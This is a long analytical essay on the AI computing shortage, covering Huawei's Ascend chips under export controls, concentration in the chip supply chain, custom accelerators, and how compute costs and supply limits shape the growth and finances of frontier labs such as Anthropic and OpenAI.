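Nvidia had little reason to count on more H200 sales to China. Beijing was already refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The article cites Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks China would rather build demand for its own chips. Washington had also just tightened its rules, and Nvidia had a backlog of Vera Rubin orders from other customers.

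The remote-access rule may affect Nvidia more than the end of H200 sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could reduce data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, or 10–14% of the October quarter's annualised rate. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably sell most of those chips to other customers, but Chinese developers will have more trouble replacing them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

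### Smaller dies for a less advanced factory

SMIC has to make fine patterns with older lithography machines, so it exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. This takes longer and creates more chances for defects on each wafer. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

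Lack of access to the leading factories has led Huawei to use smaller dies. Its main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in these chips. The Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI counts a 950 as half an H100, and its totals imply that a 910C counts as nearly 0.8 of one.

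Huawei accepted weaker chips because smaller dies are more likely to be flawless, as a calculation with an assumed yield shows. If 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone processors are flawless, the same rate of flaws per unit of area would leave 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies flawless and 35% of the 950's 400 mm² dies. A wafer holds about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At two dies per chip, it would therefore provide enough flawless dies for seven 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. Although each 950 is weaker, the wafer's total computing power would more than double. Spare circuits would improve both yields and narrow the difference.

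| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |

The two versions of the 950 use the same processor dies. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading prompts, and Epoch AI thinks its memory is similar to the type in phones. The 950DT has faster memory for generating answers and for training.

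In 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 is about seven times as fast as either version. The 950DT compares better on memory bandwidth. If it costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore more competitive in inference than their arithmetic speed suggests, provided Huawei's software uses them well.

### Memory limits production

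Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Only about a sixth of this year's chips use Chinese HBM:

| Accelerator | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

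Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped more than twice that capacity in Google's TPUs. The figures for smuggled memory are speculative because they are based on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. But even at the extremes of the estimates, Huawei reaches only about 6% of Nvidia's output.

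Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. Huawei will then depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will compete for this supply.

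If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
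| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

More memory will therefore help Huawei less each year unless its processors also improve. Smuggling memory would not close the gap with Nvidia either. Even if Huawei spent over $40 billion to obtain ten times its Chinese supply in 2028, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei has brought forward its next accelerator, the 960DT, which is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Each one needs twice as much memory as a 950DT. Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers to supply their own HBM. That suggests Huawei has too little HBM for the chips it hopes to sell, and its customers face the same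 export controls.

Huawei's researchers also plan to present a custom form of HBM in February. It has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, so it could match HBM4's bandwidth with each line running at half the speed. The design could suit Chinese factories, but a conference paper isn't evidence that they can make it in volume.

### Thousands of weaker chips in one system

Huawei compensates for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimated that year that Huawei's system was about 1.7 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as the GB200 rack but used 3.9 times the power, or 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

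The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. Each chip performs one petaflop at 8-bit precision, so together they would match the 8-bit speed of about 1,640 B300s, or 23 Nvidia racks. But unlike an Nvidia rack, the SuperPoD does not link all its chips equally well. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Messages between distant chips pass through shared links that may be congested, so the software has to keep most traffic local. Optical links also increase power use and add parts that can fail.

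In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, Liao argues that Huawei should be judged by systems such as the SuperPoD rather than by single chips. This is fair for a customer assessing what an installation can do, but it matters less for China's total supply, because each SuperPoD uses thousands of chips.

Huawei's chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 910B and 910C chips and 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Nvidia GB200 rack needs about 0.7 kilowatts for the same capacity. China has plenty of electricity, so Huawei can accept the higher power use more easily than an American company waiting for a grid connection.

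### How large is the gap?

Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 8% including the central estimate for smuggled chips. Neither figure includes capacity they rent abroad.

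However, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek is well placed to know, and serving paying users is a better test than a benchmark, so the statement is evidence that the chips work. It doesn't show that the shortage has eased, because DeepSeek didn't quantify "substantial" and 1.5 million chips a year are plenty to serve one company's model, even if they amount to less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

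Training models on Huawei's chips is harder than running them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia's. There may have been progress since. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

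Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than CUDA. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. The Ascend 950 has new circuits that support CUDA's way of running threads, which should make CUDA programs easier to port.

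### Do the controls protect a lead or build a competitor?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the export controls should stay because selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimates support this, since three million H200s are more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

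The article also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That seems too strong, because a 13-fold increase on this year's estimated total would equal half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The claim is about right, though, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

Opponents reply that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Jensen Huang argued for years that giving up China would harm the American technology industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how Chinese chips have started to run popular models and support training, and suggests that AI development could shift towards an ecosystem centred on China. This is plausible because Chinese labs that cannot buy enough Nvidia GPUs have to find and fix the faults in CANN, as large American labs have done for CUDA, and open-weight models tuned for Ascend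 could later help Huawei sell abroad.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling finished GPUs to China raises demand for Ascend chips, but Huawei already can't meet demand, so for now the ban adds little to its output. The controls on lithography machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are. A government could keep those controls and still allow sales of older GPUs to China. That would give Chinese labs more computing power immediately but weaken their incentive to improve CANN. China's refusal of most H200s suggests that it would protect Huawei's market anyway, which weakens the argument that American sales would keep Chinese developers on CUDA.

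The evidence favours the view that export controls protect a lead, at least through 2028. To become the competitor that critics of the controls fear, Huawei would need better transistors as well as better software. It plans to address the transistor problem with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors in the same area. Huawei is using the method first in phone chips, which are small and run cool, and the first Ascend AI chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in its Feynman generation in 2028.

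## Where supply is concentrated and whether new designers add to it

Huawei can design accelerators faster than it can get the wafers and memory to build them. Designers outside China have a milder form of the same problem, because they share one main foundry and three memory makers. The table compares the layers of the supply chain. Its last column gives the concentration index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points, which is 10,000 for a monopoly.

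| Layer | Suppliers that matter | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | 5 | Nvidia: about 65% of computing capacity shipped up to the end of 2025 | about 4,600 |
| Leading-edge manufacturing | 1 (Samsung and Intel far behind) | TSMC: about 90% in 2025 | at least 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | 1 (ASE, Amkor and Intel growing) | TSMC: 86% of high-end accelerators, forecast for 2027 | about 7,400 |
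| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | SK Hynix: 50% of revenue, April–June 2026 | about 3,900 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 1 | ASML: 100% | 10,000 |
| Ownership of finished chips | 5 large owners, many small | Google: about 25% of capacity at the end of 2025 | 1,200–1,400 |

TSMC's share of manufacturing is Epoch AI's estimate for all chips made on advanced processes. For accelerators outside China, TSMC's share is close to 100%. The packaging share comes from DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), which forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. longform.social lists Epoch AI's ownership totals for the companies that rank below Google: just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

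### The index for design

Take rounded shares of 65% for Nvidia and 18% for Google, and split the other 17% equally among AMD, Amazon and Huawei:

65² + 18² + 3 × (17 ÷ 3)² = 4,225 + 324 + 96 ≈ 4,600

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers shipments for the last quarter of 2025 only, when Nvidia had 65.5% of computing capacity and Google almost 22%. Those shares give an index of about 4,800, and Nvidia alone accounts for nine-tenths of it. Based on 2025 spending, of which Nvidia had about 83%, the index is around 7,000.

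The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The FTC confirmed in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as still shaping merger reviews. Five designers of equal size would exceed the limit, with an index of 2,000. If Nvidia's share fell to 50%, Google's rose to 30% and four others had 5% each, the index would still be 3,500.

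A high index is not itself illegal, but the guidelines presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. Merging two companies with percentage shares a and b raises it by 2ab, so Nvidia, at 65%, would exceed that limit by buying any designer with more than about 0.8% of the market.

### Concentration and scarcity

The most concentrated layer does not always limit production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for CoWoS, 80–85%, but shows the same contrast. A designer that needed more wafers could outbid phone and PC makers for them, but for packaging and HBM it competed almost entirely with other accelerator designers.

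That reserve of wafers is shrinking. *谁在抢CoWoS？* (华尔街见闻) cites a UBS forecast that cloud AI chips will make up 72% of demand for TSMC's 3 nm process in 2027, up from 35% in 2026. In that forecast, Apple's share of 3 nm capacity falls from 38% to 14%, while Nvidia's rises from 10% to 30%. After such a shift, accelerator designers could take few more 3 nm wafers from Apple and would mostly have to take them from each other. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

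### The same wafers, two designs

If the number of wafers is fixed, a new accelerator can raise total computing power only by getting more work out of each wafer. When asked about GPUs and custom accelerators in October 2025, C.C. Wei said "it's all using our leading-edge technologies", Wccftech reported.

The useful output of a batch of wafers is:

useful computing power = wafers × working chips per wafer × speed per chip × share of peak speed in use

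Suppose TSMC has 10,000 wafers to allocate. A GPU design yields 30 working chips per wafer, each equal to 2.5 H100s, and its users get 40% of peak speed. A custom design also yields 30 working chips per wafer, but each equals 2.3 H100s, as Google's Ironwood does. The yields and the share of peak speed are assumptions.

| Allocation | Peak (H100-equivalents) | Useful | Custom design's share of peak |
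|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 wafers to the GPU | 750,000 | 300,000 | 0% |
| 3,000 to the custom chip, which also runs at 40% | 732,000 | 292,800 | 28% |
| 3,000 to the custom chip, which runs at 50% | 732,000 | 313,500 | 28% |
| 3,000 to the custom chip at 40%, plus 500 wafers that TSMC would not otherwise have made | 766,500 | 306,600 | 32% |

The custom design takes more than a quarter of the market in all three cases, yet useful computing power changes by less than 5%. A large shift in market share is therefore poor evidence that supply has grown. To keep useful computing power from falling, the custom chip's owner has to run it at about 43.5% of peak speed (40% × 2.5 ÷ 2.3).

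If the custom chip did only 60% as much useful work per wafer as the GPU, moving 3,000 wafers to it would lower the total work done by 12%, but its owner could still save money. At the assumed Broadcom margin of 50%, Google pays $2 for each dollar of production cost. If both chips cost the same to produce per wafer, Google would pay $3.33 for the work that costs Nvidia's average customer $3.97. Nvidia's high margin gives large buyers a reason to use scarce wafers less efficiently than Nvidia would.

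Memory could also be the input that limits production. According to Epoch AI, it made up 63% of the four designers' component spending at the end of 2025. Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's B300 both have about 114 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per H100-equivalent, so moving memory from one to the other would leave total peak 8-bit computing power roughly unchanged.

### Evidence that custom accelerators get more from each chip

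The best evidence for an increase in useful work is SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, in which a Trainium3 did 4% more work than a B300 at its best point. The Trainium3 has half as much HBM, so it did about twice as much work per gigabyte. If that held across Amazon's workloads, moving HBM stacks from B300s to Trainium3s would add a good deal of computing power. But this is a single result that Amazon submitted itself, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which competes for the same memory in 2027, did even better.

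A company that knows its workload in advance can design a chip with the right balance of arithmetic and memory for it. It can also schedule training jobs for hours when few users need answers. But Google or Meta can schedule jobs the same way on GPUs they own, so only the gains from the chip's design come from adding another designer.

### Payments that expand capacity

New designers can also add supply by paying for factories or equipment that would not otherwise exist. Epoch AI cites reports that large customers have offered to finance SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines for them. Wang (2026) reports in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* that AMD and Nvidia have invested in suppliers' capacity for substrates, packaging and testing.

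Such payments probably speed up expansion, because they leave the supplier with less to lose in a slump. They are weaker evidence that new designers add to supply, since Nvidia makes them too, on a larger scale than anyone else. If Amazon had no Trainium, it would order more GPUs, and Nvidia would pass much of that demand on to TSMC and the memory makers.

Having several large customers may still persuade suppliers to build more. A foundry that depends on one designer can lose most of its orders if that designer's next product fails, but a second designer could use the idle capacity. 华尔街见闻 similarly says that having more customers makes CoWoS less dependent on one company's GPU cycle but complicates planning. Nobody has published an estimate of how much capacity exists for this reason. The effect is likely to be small in 2026 and 2027 because suppliers have already committed to most of the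 capacity for those years.

### Other processes, packagers and foundries

Designers compete less for wafers if they use different processes. In 2025 Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on versions of TSMC's 5 nm family, while AMD's MI350 series and Google's Ironwood used 3 nm. AMD and Google therefore took wafers mainly from phone makers, which increased the number of wafers used for accelerators. Trainium2 and Google's previous TPU used 5 nm, so they competed directly with Nvidia's GPUs for wafers.

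Rubin's move to 3 nm has mostly ended this separation, though AMD has partly restored it by using 2 nm for the MI455X's arithmetic dies. A new accelerator could avoid the queue by using an older process, but it would get less computing power from each wafer. TSMC is also converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm.

Packaging companies other than TSMC are adding capacity. According to 华尔街见闻, ASE (with its subsidiary SPIL) and Amkor will raise their combined capacity for CoWoS-type packaging from 50,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 80,000 a year later. That would be about a third of the industry's total. But DIGITIMES expects companies other than TSMC to package only 14% of high-end accelerators in 2027, or about 3.7 million.

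The difference is mainly due to CPUs. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports that TSMC gives accelerators priority for its own packaging, so orders for server CPUs are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. This indirectly increases the supply of accelerators by leaving more of TSMC's CoWoS lines free for them.

The same shift makes Nvidia's position in packaging look weaker than it is. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Nvidia's share of CoWoS demand will fall from 56% in 2026 to 45% in 2027, even though its demand will rise from 780,000 wafers to 1.2 million. AMD's demand will rise from 130,000 to 530,000. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) attributes the change to demand for processors for AI agents. More than half of AMD's increase is for its Venice server CPUs, which mostly go to packaging companies other than TSMC.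 Without those CPUs, Nvidia's share would fall from about 58% to 50%, so around a quarter of the decline comes from AMD's server CPUs rather than rival accelerators.

Processor dies made by a foundry other than TSMC would add the most to supply. A company starting a new design can choose Samsung or Intel at a lower cost than a company moving an existing chip, because it has no TSMC layout to redo. But neither foundry is likely to make many data-centre accelerators before 2028. Among the companies that already ship in volume, Huawei makes a small addition to supply, but the clearest one, because it uses SMIC wafers and CXMT memory that designers outside China would hardly use.

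On balance, most of the computing power in custom accelerators shipped in 2026 and 2027 would have existed anyway as GPUs. New designers add some supply by using memory better and financing suppliers, but far less than their market shares. This could change from 2028, when TSMC's new factories open and Intel and Samsung may have more outside customers.

### What the successful programmes shared

Google and Amazon together shipped more than a quarter of the world's new AI computing capacity in the last three months of 2025. Both had enough work to keep their chips in use, Google from its own services and models and Amazon mostly from Anthropic. Each shipped far more than any plausible break-even volume.

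They also controlled the software between the model and the chip, and the engineers at Google and Anthropic who wrote the models could adapt them to the hardware. A large workload was not enough for Microsoft, because the models it served came largely from OpenAI, which had developed them on Nvidia's GPUs. Meta has done best with recommendation models, where it controls the whole system.

Amazon and Google also accepted years of modest results. Amazon took about ten years after buying Annapurna to reach large volumes, and Google had used its TPU for about as long before Anthropic placed its first large order. Intel worked on accelerators for a similar period but kept changing architecture.

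Google leaves most of the physical design of its TPUs to Broadcom, while Amazon does more of the design work for its chips at Annapurna, with support from outside companies such as Marvell and Alchip, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes. Google also depends less on any single outside customer than Amazon does, because it could use its TPUs for its own work if Anthropic left.

AMD has succeeded on a smaller scale without a large workload of its own. Its agreements with OpenAI and Meta suggest that a few committed buyers can substitute for an internal workload, but that the chip seller has to pay for their commitment.

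A company that starts designing AI chips now needs to reserve wafers, packaging and HBM several years ahead, which mattered less when Google and Amazon began. OpenAI and Anthropic have the workload and the engineers to succeed, so supply is the condition they are least likely to meet.

### Does the power move to the hyperscalers?

Ownership is the least concentrated layer in the table. Its index is 1,200 to 1,400, below the guidelines' threshold, assuming that no company outside the five hyperscalers held more than 5% of the world's capacity. But the hyperscalers' combined share has been rising, and custom accelerators are likely to raise it further.

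In the October quarter, companies other than hyperscalers bought 44% of Nvidia's data-centre products. Google, by contrast, still keeps most of its TPUs, and Amazon keeps all its Trainium chips. Chips from a wafer that goes to Google or Amazon instead of Nvidia are therefore more likely to end up in a hyperscaler's data centre.

This overstates the effect, because without TPUs Google would have bought more GPUs and left fewer for everyone else. Custom accelerators increase the hyperscalers' share of ownership only if the hyperscalers get more chips in total than they would have got from Nvidia alone. That is quite likely during a shortage, because a hyperscaler with its own chips has a separate claim on TSMC's capacity.

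The change in chip design is clearer. Each hyperscaler that builds its own accelerator gains an alternative to Nvidia, but a small company gains one only if it rents the chips from that hyperscaler. Smaller buyers will have more choice from 2027 if Google's outside sales grow as fast as Morgan Stanley forecasts and Amazon starts offering Trainium outside AWS as planned.

Some of Nvidia's bargaining power is also moving to its suppliers, because more designers are bidding for the same wafers and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. TSMC's gross margin has risen over the past year, while Nvidia expects its own to fall.

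## What the shortage does to the pace and cost of frontier AI

Rival chip designers add little to total supply for now. The frontier labs' computing power has still grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of it each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that this faster growth could end within a few years.

### How long labs can outgrow the world's supply

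Because most labs rent their chips or share them with a parent company, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) works out their use from power capacity, spending and the size of known data centres:

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the 16 million running worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
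| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together, the five labs used about 38% of the world's running capacity. If new chips take two quarters to install instead of one, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the labs used about half of them. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and other cloud customers used the rest.

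OpenAI says it had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, quadrupling in each of those two years, because newer chips do more work per watt. The world's total tripled in 2025.

If both rates stay constant, the lab's share grows each year by the ratio between them. The time until it reaches a ceiling is:

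T = ln(maximum share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(lab growth ÷ world growth)

Epoch AI's example gives OpenAI and Anthropic a combined share of 20%, with fourfold growth against threefold. They would reach 80% in:

T = ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.386 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 4.8 years

| Change to the example | Years until the ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| Ceiling of 50% | 3.2 |
| World growth of 2.5 times a year | 2.9 |
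| Ceiling of 50% and world growth of 2.5 times | 1.9 |
| All five labs, starting from 38% | 2.6 |
| Lab growth of only 3.3 times a year | 14.5 |

A share of 80% is unlikely while Google and Meta need chips for search and advertising, and while cloud companies have long contracts with other customers. A ceiling of 50% is more realistic. Epoch AI more recently estimates that new capacity worldwide is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and total capacity will approach the same growth rate if that rate persists. On those assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would stop growing faster than the world total at the end of 2027.

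Nvidia says the leading labs account for about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year, according to 东方财富网. That is close to the 18% of running capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but mostly by coincidence, because Nvidia's figure leaves out TPUs, Trainium and probably most rented GPUs. Starting the formula from 15% would give 5.8 years, which is probably too long.

Once the labs reach their ceiling, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. A tenfold increase takes 20 months at fourfold annual growth, 25 months at threefold and 30 months at 2.5-fold. Progress would slow but not stop, because labs could still improve their algorithms and train new models on the computing power they have. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers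 this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### What a lower Nvidia margin would buy

If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75% to 50%, its price would drop from four times its production cost to twice that cost. The same chip would cost half as much. Servers account for 60% of the annual cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If server prices fell by half, a fixed budget would buy:

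1 ÷ (1 − 0.6 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.43 times as much computing

The gain is uncertain because servers include parts that Nvidia buys from others, while Nvidia also supplies some of the networking equipment outside the servers. If Nvidia's products made up only 45% of the cost, the gain would be 1.29-fold. In Epoch AI's separate estimate of construction costs, hardware accounts for $30 billion of every $44 billion, which would raise the gain to 1.52-fold.

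A one-time 1.43-fold increase would equal less than five months of growth at 2.5 times a year (ln 1.43 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.39 years), or less than four months at three times a year. The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how much the shortage delays AI. If demand exceeds supply by 30–50%, the range an analyst put to TSMC in July, closing the gap would add about three to five months of growth to the world's computing capacity.

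Lower prices give buyers more computing only if suppliers can produce more chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a price cut moves money from Nvidia to its customers. In the October quarter, cutting Nvidia's margin to 50% would have moved about $57 billion. More than half of that would have gone to hyperscalers, which would have little reason to pass it on to the labs that rent from them.

Rents show how little the price of a chip matters to a lab during a shortage. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 racks at $8.5 million per megawatt. At 120 kilowatts a rack, that is about $1.60 per GPU-hour if every GPU runs around the clock. SpaceX recently charged $10 to $12 per GPU-hour for small Blackwell clusters. Large customers with long contracts pay much less, and idle time raises the owner's cost for each hour of use. But halving the price of the servers would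 save the owner only about 50 cents per GPU-hour.

### What Anthropic pays for computing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending has grown about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown threefold.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026 shows how the shortage raises computing costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts.

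That explanation is incomplete, because the quarter also included $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes them and stock-based pay, is a better guide. It fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of short-term computing. On revenue of $17 billion, that drop is worth about $0.7 billion, or 7% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter.

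Anthropic's contract with SpaceX may be an expensive one. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use SpaceX's Colossus data centres, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If it covered only Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The actual rate is lower because of the Colossus 2 capacity, but by an unknown amount.

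Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. By November it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

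Spread evenly over ten years, the $895 billion would come to about $90 billion a year. According to Nvidia, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the company's power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that its customers can leave at any time. A lab that commits early has to pay even if demand falls, but waiting for certainty means paying short-term prices.

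### Research or customers

A lab short of chips also has to divide them between research and paying customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Revenue for the six months was about $16.4 billion, so Anthropic spent less than 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve customers.

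At that ratio, a lab can afford very high rents for the chips that serve its customers, and a shortage puts more pressure on research. Suppose a lab uses 70% of its computing for research and 30% for customers. If it moves a tenth of the total from research to customers, it can serve a third more of them, but research loses a seventh of its computing. Research took more than half of OpenAI's computing in 2024 and roughly half in 2025. OpenAI's total grew so fast that research still gained computing, though less than it would have at the 2024 split.

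Research also needs more inference than it used to. Epoch AI found that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Running these agents uses chips that could otherwise serve customers.

Customers notice the shortage when they hit usage limits. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* says that someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same flat subscription. Providers therefore cap heavy use and send easy questions to smaller models. Anthropic, for example, made its mid-sized Sonnet model the default.

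The evidence is weaker that the shortage has made services unreliable or led companies to drop products. Alderson, a blogger who follows AI capacity, reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's chat service had been fully available for 98.92% of the previous 30 days, leaving nearly eight hours of trouble. He blamed high demand, but outages have other causes too. The newsletter FutureParty says OpenAI dropped its video generator Sora to free up computing power. Sora used a lot of it, but OpenAI could also have dropped Sora because it didn't earn enough.

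### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

Token prices can fall while GPU rents rise, as they did in 2026, because the cost of a token depends on how many tokens a GPU produces:

cost per token = rent per GPU-hour ÷ tokens per GPU-hour

Suppose a GPU rents for $4 an hour and produces 10 million tokens in that time, so a million tokens cost 40 cents. If the rent rises to $4.80 but better software and a smaller model triple the output, a million tokens cost 16 cents, or 60% less.

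The lower price increases use. If customers buy 3.5 times as many tokens and each GPU produces three times as many, they need 17% more GPU-hours than before (3.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.17). When no more GPUs are available, rents rise. Rents would fall if use grew by less than output per GPU. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the increase in demand from greater efficiency a classic Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal.

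Two techniques get more output from the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the large model's weights are read from memory less often. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Chunked prefill starts processing the next users' prompts on arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle while waiting for memory.

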